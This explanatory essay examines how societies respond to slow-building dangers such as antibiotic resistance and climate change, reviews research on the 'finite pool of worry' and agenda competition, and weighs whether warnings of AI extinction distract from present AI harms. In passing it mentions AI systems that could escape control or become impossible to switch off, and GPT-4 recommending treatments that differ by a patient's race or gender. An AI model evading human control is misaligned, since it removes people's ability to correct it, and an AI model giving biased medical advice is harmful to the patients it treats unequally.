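Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of it could breed resistant microbes. Resistance now kills more people each year than most disasters that make the news. A large international study in *The Lancet* in 2024 estimated that 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have lived if the drugs had worked, and that resistant bacteria played some part in 4.71 million deaths. On current trends, the first figure would reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

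Deaths from antibiotic-resistant infections rarely look like a single problem, because patients die of pneumonia or sepsis, often after another illness, and the death certificate may not mention resistance. In 2016 a woman in Nevada died of an infection that none of the 26 antibiotics available in the United States could treat, and her case made headlines around the world for a few days.

Doctors and drug companies have little incentive to address antibiotic resistance. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic to protect strangers may upset the patient. A company that develops a new antibiotic is supposed to sell as little of it as possible, so that bacteria don't become resistant to it too. The American firm Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

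At a UN meeting in September 2024, governments promised to cut the deaths in which antimicrobial resistance plays a part by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. That would still leave about 4.5 million a year. They also set a goal of \$100 million in start-up funding to help countries pay for their national plans. Nearly all countries had such a plan by then, but only 11% had set aside money for it. The following year Britain announced it would close the Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories and monitoring in poorer countries.

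Farming has done better. The Netherlands set targets for cutting antibiotic use in livestock, and sales of the drugs fell by more than half between 2009 and 2014. Public alarm about resistant bacteria in pigs and chicken helped bring about the targets, but the cuts continued after the alarm faded.

### Dangers that people forget

Three famous cases are a poor sample. People remember the ozone layer because the story ended well, and climate change because it's still in the news. Research on lesser-known dangers partly corrects for this.

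The political scientists Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard study "creeping crises", threats to shared values or vital systems that develop over a long time and give advance signs, while attention comes and goes and authorities do too little. Antimicrobial resistance is one of their cases. Their work shows that a danger can be public knowledge for decades and still get an inadequate response, which counts against the idea that noticing is the main obstacle. But because their definition requires an inadequate response, it excludes dangers that governments dealt with in time, so their cases can't show how often governments fail.

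*Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume study by the European Environment Agency (2001 and 2013), covers more than 30 cases, including damage to the ozone layer. Asbestos is among the worst. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm asbestos dust did to workers, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. By the time victims fell ill, decades after breathing the dust, their employers had often closed or could blame something else. The agency mostly chose warnings that had proved right, so this collection also over-represents failures.

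The second volume did look for mistakes in the other direction, examining 88 supposed false alarms in which regulators had acted against a harmless product. It found that only four really were false alarms. That is reassuring for anyone inclined to act early, but it doesn't provide the representative sample that Schubert's critic wanted, because an ignored warning that came to nothing would probably appear in neither list.

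### What went with action

Societies acted most strongly where action was cheap, few companies had to change, and those companies could hope to sell a replacement. A visible shock helped but was not always enough. Doctors could see the harm in the asbestos victims they treated, and climate disasters haven't brought emissions down.

Standing bodies and legal targets were also associated with action, but they may not have caused it, because governments may accept binding rules mainly where they expect compliance to be easy. Later decisions are better evidence that these institutions had an effect. In 1987, governments had not agreed to phase out CFCs completely or to limit HFCs, and the British ministers who lost in court would presumably have preferred to keep their plans. In these cases, a timetable or a law led to decisions that governments might otherwise have put off.

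The form of the obligation matters too. The ozone treaty combines binding cuts, scheduled reviews, independent measurements and money for poorer countries. The Paris Agreement also has scheduled reviews, but lets each government decide the size of its cuts. The 2024 promises on antimicrobial resistance include a numerical target and a deadline, but no penalty for missing them.

### Where AI differs

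Reviews every four years suit a gas that stays in the air for a century, but AI changes much faster. With the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every seven months, a standing body would have to meet every 14 months to limit growth between meetings to a factor of four. It could also tie its decisions less to the calendar and more to events, such as an insurer's staff failing a test of working without AI.

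AI is also harder to replace than CFCs were, and in this respect it is more like fossil fuels. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so people gave up almost nothing when they stopped using CFCs. In a gradual catastrophe, the danger comes from AI doing people's work better and more cheaply, which is what customers pay for. A safer substitute would have to leave some of that work to people, so it would cost more.

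Rivalry between states makes agreement harder still. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so staying out meant losing customers, and refrigerators that used CFCs gave no army an advantage. By contrast, a country that refused to limit AI might grow faster and build better weapons. Cheating would also be harder to detect. Air samples taken hundreds of kilometres away can reveal CFC-11 from a secret factory, but a ministry can hand its decisions to AI without leaving any trace outside the building. Outside observers can easily see large data centres but can't easily tell what they are doing.

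The biggest doubt is whether a late response could repair the damage. The world acted on ozone after the hole had opened, and the ozone layer will probably still recover, because chlorine slowly leaves the stratosphere once people stop adding more. Gradual disempowerment might not be reversible in the same way. Switching off an AI system wouldn't bring back the officials who once did its job, and people might no longer have the power to switch it off.

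Antimicrobial resistance may be a closer comparison, because bacteria adapt to what people do. In 1995 Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster. Within five years, resistance to related drugs in one common gut bacterium fell from 73% to 6% of samples from chickens. In pigs it stayed at about 20%, because they were still getting another antibiotic, tylosin, and the genes for resisting the two drugs were linked, so using tylosin preserved resistance to both. Resistance in pigs fell only after farmers also cut back on tylosin. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the economy, culture and the state are similarly connected, so that undoing the damage in one would fail as long as the other two stayed as they were.

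## Does concern about one danger crowd out concern about another?

The death of a Nevada woman whose infection resisted every available antibiotic was in the news for only a few days in January 2017. Newer stories may have pushed hers out of the news, and readers who had been alarmed about antibiotics may have become less alarmed because they began worrying about something else. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

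### A limited supply of worry

In 1991, the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer asked people how they would like to time pairs of emotional events. Most preferred two pieces of bad news to arrive on different days. Linville and Fischer thought that coping with distress draws on limited resources, so people want time to recover before more bad news arrives.

Elke Weber, a psychologist at Princeton University, applied this idea to public dangers. If worrying takes effort, people can only do so much of it at once, so a new worry should reduce older ones. This hypothesis is known as the finite pool of worry. Some early evidence came from Argentine farmers, whose concern about politics fell as their concern about the climate rose. Weber and others also found that people cared less about climate change, or doubted it more, after the 2008 recession.

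The recession is a weak test of whether one concern crowds out another. Surveys from before and after it mostly covered different people, and politicians were also arguing about climate change in those years. Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, notes that studies following the same people over time have typically found no such effect. The hypothesis also draws on Linville and Fischer, who were writing about resources that recover, perhaps within days, whereas a recession can last more than a year.

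### What the pandemic did to worry about the climate

COVID-19 was a better test, because it arrived suddenly, frightened many people and had little to do with the climate. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) asked 1,858 people in the United Kingdom the same questions in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. Ratings of how serious it was for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. If anything, people had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked in 2020 which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. About equal numbers chose each as the bigger threat to the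 United Kingdom.

Beiser-McGrath studied a much larger British panel, surveyed in November 2019 and June 2020, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On a scale from 0 (economic growth first) to 10 (environment first), people moved an average of about 0.26 points towards growth. The share who named the climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by about 0.8 percentage points. People who had newly begun to worry about their living costs moved strongly towards growth, which is what we would expect if people have a finite pool of worry.

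Both results can be right, because the questions differ. Someone can think climate change is exactly as serious as before and still want the government to save jobs first. And because people can name only one issue as the most important, those who switched to the pandemic had to stop naming something else. The same applies when polls ask people to rank AI against climate change. The starting dates may matter too. School strikes and street protests over the climate grew during 2019, so concern could have risen between April and November and then fallen back by June, leaving Evensen's respondents roughly where they began.

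Studies of social media found far larger changes. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, compared the number of tweets about climate change with daily COVID-19 cases and deaths. Climate tweets fell from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter had more users and the United States had worse wildfires. Dunaief, in the newspaper column *D. None of the Above*, reports their estimate that every thousand new deaths meant 3,308 fewer climate tweets. On a day with 3,000 deaths, roughly the American peak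 in early 2021, that is about 9,900 fewer tweets, compared with a daily average of about 22,000 in 2019.

A drop in climate tweets shows only that people were talking about something else. Smirnov and Hsieh also found that the remaining climate tweets contained less fear and anger when COVID-19 was worse, which is better evidence for a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), which covers nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022, found the same pattern with three different methods of scoring emotion. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. But different people may have been tweeting. If the most anxious campaigners had switched to posting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would have contained less fear and anger even if nobody had become less worried about the climate.

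### Worry and attention

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately to try to distinguish a finite pool of worry from a finite pool of attention. If attention is the finite pool, people who pay more attention to one threat pay less to others, whether or not they worry less about them. According to an earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), they collected about 15,000 survey responses in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York between December 2019 and August 2020, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Another 5,000 responses came from a representative American survey in April 2020.

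As COVID-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. In the tables published with *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, people reported slightly fewer thoughts about climate change and very slightly more worry about it when case numbers were higher. In the American survey, people who were one point more worried about COVID-19 were about half a point more worried about climate change, even after the researchers allowed for politics, age and income. That could be because some people worry more in general, but this can't explain why, when the same person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too.

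The surveys and the tweets may conflict less than they seem to. Surveys can miss something because the question itself puts the subject in a person's mind. Suppose a woman thought about climate change ten times a month in 2019, and each time her worry was 6 out of 10. In the spring of 2020 she thought about it only four times a month, but it worried her just as much when she did. A survey would have recorded 6 both times. But if

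$$\text{total worry} = \text{number of thoughts} \times \text{worry per thought}$$

then her monthly total fell from 60 to 24. Whether her worry had shrunk depends on which figure matters. The total may be a better guide to whether she writes to her representative, and the 6 to how she votes if a referendum puts the question in front of her.

Results from other places are mixed. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, found a fall in climate concern among a panel of 7,998 Norwegians. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes that fall as small and cites another study in which concern rose in several European countries.

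Błaszczyk and Dyczek's study used a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023, well over a year into the full-scale Russian invasion. The war would presumably use up people's capacity for worry if any event could. Among people who said it had changed their lives completely, about 56% were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. There is no pre-war survey of the same people, so the difference may come from people who worry about everything giving high answers to both questions.

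Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, found the reverse in Nanjing, China, where people considered air pollution less of a risk in 2022 than in 2018–2019. The air had become cleaner and people trusted the government more to control pollution, but neither change explained the fall statistically. The surveys were at least three years apart and recruited people differently, so it's hard to be sure that the pandemic was responsible.

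Experiments avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing who hears about the other danger. In one that Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite, Europeans who saw a message mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than those who saw a message about the climate alone. In another, a reminder of the war in Ukraine didn't make Germans less willing to support climate action. So worry about one danger may sometimes reduce worry about another, but usually only slightly, whereas the loss of attention in 2020 was large.

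### Competition for space in the news

The best-known account of how public attention to a problem rises and falls is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) by the economist Anthony Downs. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, things are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event brings alarm, along with great confidence that society can solve the problem.
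3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored.
5. In the post-problem stage, attention stays low with occasional revivals.

In a student guide to the theory, Simonpoli (2023) illustrates the second stage with the murder of George Floyd and the photograph of a drowned child on a Turkish beach.

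Crowding out plays only a minor part in this cycle. Downs noted that while interest in one problem is declining, another is usually entering its second stage, and its novelty gives it a stronger claim on attention. But cost and boredom could end the public's interest even without a rival problem. He also thought that the conditions behind a problem are often worse before its discovery than at the height of public interest, so attention is a poor guide to severity. Organisations founded during the period of enthusiasm often survive into the last stage, and the US Environmental Protection Agency, created in 1970, still exists.

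Jian-Hua Zhu, a communication researcher, gave competition the main role in his zero-sum theory of the agenda (1992). If $s_i$ is the share of attention that issue $i$ receives, the shares must add up to one, so any changes in them must add up to zero:

$$\sum_i s_i = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i \Delta s_i = 0$$

Zhu tested the theory on the United States around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, when the war, a recession and the federal budget deficit were all prominent, and concluded that the issues gained attention at each other's expense.

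When one topic takes up a larger share of attention, the others must lose some of theirs, but they don't necessarily shrink in equal proportion. Evensen and colleagues also looked at 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. From March to August 2020, 1.511% of them contained the word "covid", and the share containing "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. If every other topic had shrunk in proportion, the "climate" share would have fallen only to 0.143%. Many tweets about the pandemic didn't use the word "covid", but even if the pandemic had taken up 15% of all tweets, a proportional decline would have left the "climate" share at about 0.123%.

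The pandemic drew attention unevenly from other subjects, such as football, recipes and the climate. It may have drawn most from subjects that appealed to the same people, those who like to discuss public affairs. Lockdowns also stopped the climate marches, and governments postponed that year's UN climate conference. The loss of these events would have reduced the number of climate tweets even if people's attention had been unlimited.

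Slow dangers seem to be at a disadvantage in this competition. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined how 466 news sources in 123 countries covered natural disasters abroad, using 135 million articles. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got heavy coverage, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures got less. The number of deaths strongly affected coverage, so a danger that has yet to kill anyone, or whose victims are hard to count, is likely to get less of it.

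### Why governments ignore problems and then overreact

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied government attention using decades of records of American congressional hearings, laws and budgets. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they argue that a government can work on many problems at once only by leaving most of them to specialists, who tend to make small adjustments. Large changes need the attention of top politicians, who can consider only a few problems at a time. Even when a problem gets that attention, committees and vetoes make it hard to act.

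If governments adjusted smoothly to a large number of independent signals, yearly changes in spending should roughly follow a bell curve, with plenty of moderate changes. Jones and Baumgartner found more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and far more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. They attribute this to governments ignoring problems until the pressure is too great and then overreacting.

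Suppose the spending needed to address a problem grows by \$1 billion each year, but the government only revisits the budget when it has fallen \$8 billion short. Spending stays flat for seven years. In the eighth, frightened politicians add the missing \$8 billion and another \$4 billion to be safe. The government seems indifferent for seven years and panicked in the eighth, though the problem grew at the same rate throughout.

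Competition from other problems makes the wait longer, because a shortfall of \$8 billion may not get anyone's attention during a war. But committees and vetoes would still cause delays if the agenda were empty, so a government's neglect of a slow problem doesn't prove that something urgent displaced it.

### The Olympics and disaster relief

Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), found that news about unrelated events changed American aid to victims of natural disasters abroad. Researchers need cases like this to show that crowding out affects what governments do.

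One storm in India killed about 250 people at a quiet time for news. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid. Another storm in India killed 278 people in May 1999, on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The ambassador made no declaration, and the victims got no American government relief.

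Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The main American television networks covered about 10% of them on the evening news, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about 19%.

Comparing the disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading, because terrible disasters attract both coverage and aid, and officials who have already decided to help may tip off reporters. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two things that changed the coverage of a disaster but had nothing to do with how much help its victims needed. One was the Olympic Games. The other, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes that the networks gave to their top three stories. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, those stories took up 16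 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

A disaster that happened during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three stories took up 2.4 minutes more than usual over the following weeks, coverage became 4 points less likely and relief 3 points less likely. An earthquake doesn't become less destructive because athletes are competing somewhere else, so the drop in relief must have another cause. The size of the effect of coverage on relief is roughly one drop divided by the other:

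$$\frac{\text{change in relief}}{\text{change in coverage}} = \frac{-3}{-4} = 0.75$$

With more careful statistics, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that news coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points upwards. The estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which get on television only when there is little other news. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have received aid with or without coverage, and many small landslides would have received none either way. Averaged over all disasters, the effect was probably no more than 16 points.

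Eisensee and Strömberg checked in two ways whether big events might distract officials directly, without television playing any part. Leaving out the politically troubled Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984 made no difference to the link between the Olympics and relief. The overall results also persisted when they dropped the third of cases with the highest news pressure. A huge scandal might lead an official to neglect a flood, but it's hard to see why she would pay more attention to floods because the news was unusually dull.

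This is the best evidence that crowding out can spread from one kind of attention to another, here from news coverage to funding. However, it concerns small, fast decisions. Until 2002, a declaration let the ambassador spend up to \$25,000 immediately, and more could follow. Two weeks of sports coverage would be unlikely to change a budget that a ministry spends three years negotiating.

Eisensee and Strömberg found that a drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of television coverage, yet droughts were among the disasters that most often received relief. This must be partly because the droughts on record killed more people on average than any other type of disaster. Droughts also last long enough for governments to ask for help and for officials to respond. Slow disasters can evidently get help without much television coverage, at least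 once they are killing people.

### When concerns help each other

A frightening event can also make people more worried about other things. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of someone's death and then estimate how many people die from various causes. The story raised their estimates for many causes, including ones unlike the one in the story. Psychologists call this affect generalisation, and a finite pool of worry predicts the opposite.

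Something similar seems to happen in newsrooms. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get on the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. They had been looking for "disaster fatigue", which would have made coverage less likely. An editor who has just run a story about an earthquake probably finds it easier to run a second.

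Attention to problems that share a cause can also rise together. In Sisco and colleagues' data, news coverage of climate change and terrorism fell as coverage of COVID-19 rose, but coverage of the economy and unemployment increased because the pandemic was putting people out of work. People may also link two dangers that merely look alike. The study *Credible Threat* found that people consider pandemics and climate change similar in many ways, but Sisco and colleagues found that this perceived similarity accounted for only part of the link between the two worries.

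A shared remedy has a more practical benefit, since one law or payment can deal with both problems. The ozone treaty's limits on HFCs do this, as does insulating homes, which cuts both heating bills and emissions. Beiser-McGrath concludes that governments should combine climate and economic policy, and cites research in which people became more willing to accept a carbon price when the revenue was returned to the public. When remedies conflict, acting on one concern can set back another even if both get enough attention. Germany closed eight nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it burned more coal than it would have with them running.

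The same people can also be willing to campaign about two problems, or campaigners on one can learn from campaigners on the other. In the early 1990s, American breast cancer campaigners borrowed tactics from AIDS activists. In 1992, Congress put \$210 million for breast cancer into the army's research budget, partly because the rules at the time prevented it from moving money from defence to health. This meant the money didn't have to come from research on AIDS or any other disease.

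A shared constituency can also be a disadvantage. Natural allies often need the same reporter, committee or donor, and a charity with one lobbyist can't send her to two hearings on the same morning. The British tweets from 2020 suggest that competition may be fiercest between such allies. The two sides of the AI debate are in this position because they share a technology and largely the same regulators. Experiments on messages about extinction test whether one side's gain is the other's loss.

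Concerns tend to compete when someone has to choose between them to fill a fixed number of places, and to reinforce each other when one event or measure covers both. Neither outcome depends much on how many things a person can worry about.

### A slow risk with no date

A slow risk can lose this kind of competition even if it is more important than most of its rivals. Suppose that a cabinet has eleven problems and gives its full attention each month to whichever seems most urgent. The urgency of ten of them jumps around at random between 0 and 100. The eleventh is a slow risk, with the same urgency every month. If that urgency is $u$, the chance that the slow risk comes top in a given month is

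$$P = \left(\frac{u}{100}\right)^{10}$$

The table also gives the chance of a place if the cabinet can deal with three problems a month.

| Urgency of the slow risk | Chance of being top | Chance of being in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 80 | 11% | 68% |
| 90 | 35% | 93% |

A slow risk with an urgency of 60 is more urgent than the others are on average, but it ranks first in only about one month in 165. In the remaining months, at least one of the others is temporarily more urgent. This can happen even if ministers consider the slow risk important and voters keep worrying about it. A survey could find steady public concern for years while the cabinet never discussed the subject.

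Real problems aren't random, and a slow risk usually grows. But its growth brings it little extra attention until late. Even at an urgency of 80, it ranks first only about once every nine months, and if it has no deadline, ministers can always put it off until the next meeting. Jones and Baumgartner's work suggests that when ministers finally turn to it, their response will be abrupt and perhaps excessive. The response will probably also target whatever event prompted it. After a large AI-driven fraud, for example, a government might pass strict identity-check laws that do nothing about its own growing dependence on AI.

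According to Downs, problems tend to fade from attention when most people don't suffer much from them, when they result from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and when they aren't exciting to watch. Gradual disempowerment would meet all three conditions for most of its course. Accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it, would produce more events, such as blackouts and fake videos of politicians, and each could draw some attention to the larger danger if people saw the connection.

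Making a slow risk seem more urgent can get it onto the agenda, but reserving a place for it may work better. If the cabinet had to discuss the risk every January, whatever else was happening, it would come up in one month out of twelve, about 14 times as often as a risk with an urgency of 60 would come top on its own. The ozone treaty's four-yearly reviews work in roughly this way. Governments wrote these reviews into the treaty in 1987, when they were already paying attention to the problem. A risk that has never had such attention would need it before governments reserved a place for it.

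## Does talk of extinction distract from the harm AI does now?

People who warn about extinction have been trying to draw attention to the risk for years, most visibly with a 2023 statement. Critics object that these warnings draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

### The charge

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. She calls people "excoded" if AI systems have harmed them, and in Strickland's *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini* she says the "x-risk" that concerns her is the risk of being excoded. She means both weapons that decide whom to kill and systems that kill slowly by keeping people from health care, housing or work. In answers for CogX, a technology festival in London, she wanted companies and governments to deal with demonstrated harms "rather than focusing solely on hypothetical existential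 risks". The word "solely" leaves some room for work on existential risks.

In *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that people give extinction too much weight because it makes good headlines. They think this draws attention away from biased algorithms, invented facts, misinformation, lost creative work and threats to privacy. In one preliminary study they cite, the AI model GPT-4 recommended different treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. They also think talk of extinction hides AI's benefits, such as two new antibiotics that researchers found with its help. But they end by asking readers to take existential risk seriously alongside these concerns.

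Jecker and colleagues don't measure attention. Their closest evidence is a 2023 poll by *Nature*, in which 58% of 1,600 scientists said AI tools could entrench bias in research. The statement on extinction came out the same year, so if anything the poll suggests that worry about present harms continued despite it, at least among scientists thinking about their own work.

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, accuses technology leaders of marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She says they lobby to police themselves so that existing laws won't make them liable, and calls the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules it has to follow. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing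 Harms of AI*, says the public is also overlooking data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

### Displacing attention and meaning to

These critics claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and that companies intend it to. The two claims need different evidence because either could be true without the other. A company could warn of extinction to hide its biased hiring software and fail because reporters covered both, while a sincere professor with no financial stake in AI could give the same warning and reduce coverage of the software without meaning to.

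Jecker and colleagues say that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about ethics. That is a good reason to check what executives say, but it doesn't tell us whether they will overstate or understate a risk. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about the article, goes further and says technology leaders *know* that fear of distant calamities can eclipse present harms, but it offers no evidence that they know this.

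The limited evidence on motives is mixed. Some executives have made the same argument as the critics, so if extinction talk is an industry strategy, part of the industry opposes it. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential threats at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

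There are also signs that some insiders believe the warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction and thinks the constant focus on such "fantasies" has made matters worse. But he says Coxon helped show what people at the two companies are thinking. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, still describes extinction as a story the AI industry imposed. Both accounts could be right, since an executive can sincerely believe his product might end the world and still benefit commercially from the implication that it's very powerful.

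### The argument, premise by premise

Most versions of the charge appear in interviews and opinion pieces, which seldom spell out the reasoning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
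   - It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk does distract from the harm AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from present harms.

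Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold to \$25.2 billion in 2023. The success of ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than talk of extinction does, and it probably explains much of that talk as well. Two of the critics, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, seem to think that hype leads to fear rather than the reverse. They complained in Scientific American in 2023 that "AI doomers" cite grand company claims that outsiders can't test.

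Swoboda and colleagues think executives are prominent in the debate mainly because of their money and power. Tobacco and energy companies also had influence over policy, and they used it to play down risks. Nor do AI companies talk only about the distant future. In early 2024, Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from taking safety concerns to regulators, which a company trying to spread alarm about AI would have little reason to do.

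Swoboda and colleagues cite California as evidence that talk of extinction has not distracted politicians from present harms. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the vetoed bill still took months of committee hearings, lobbying and staff time, and the critics say time is scarce. Newsom also signed a milder law on catastrophic risk a year later.

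Even if all four effects were real, the second premise would hold only if attention were zero-sum. Swoboda and colleagues say it often isn't, though they allow for "some" distraction. Their example is cleaning bias and abuse out of AI training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about a system that escapes control. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Readers who apply the conflict-of-interest test to executives should apply it here too, although the paper's objections to the premises don't depend on who makes them.

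### What extinction headlines do to worry

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

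In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

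The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how ratings of present harms changed among people who read about extinction.

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
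|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of them would look true by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

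Six of the seven changes are increases, and only one of those is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in May, should worry defenders of extinction talk, because people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have a smaller impact. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't reappear in June. A rough calculation from the published June figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. However, the June participants were all American, so the May result could still be real for Britons.

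In June people also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read, and rated the two as roughly equal in impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

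The experiments are good evidence against one version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. They provide little evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since each participant saw five headlines in one sitting. Participants could also give every danger a nine, because rating one highly didn't require rating another lower. The questionnaire also reminded them of present harms, much as surveys during the pandemic reminded people of climate change.

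*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a survey of volunteers can't settle what happens in a parliament or a research council. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". A senator's aide might rate both extinction and present harms as serious dangers but have time for a hearing on only one.

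### Laws, grants and searches

Nobody can run that experiment on a legislature, so the next best evidence is what happened after the spring of 2023, when extinction was suddenly in the news. If talk of extinction was displacing attention to present harms, the number of laws, grants and searches concerned with those harms should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly.

The policy record from 2023 mostly doesn't fit the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". (Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.) Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections, though introducing a bill is an easy way to show interest.

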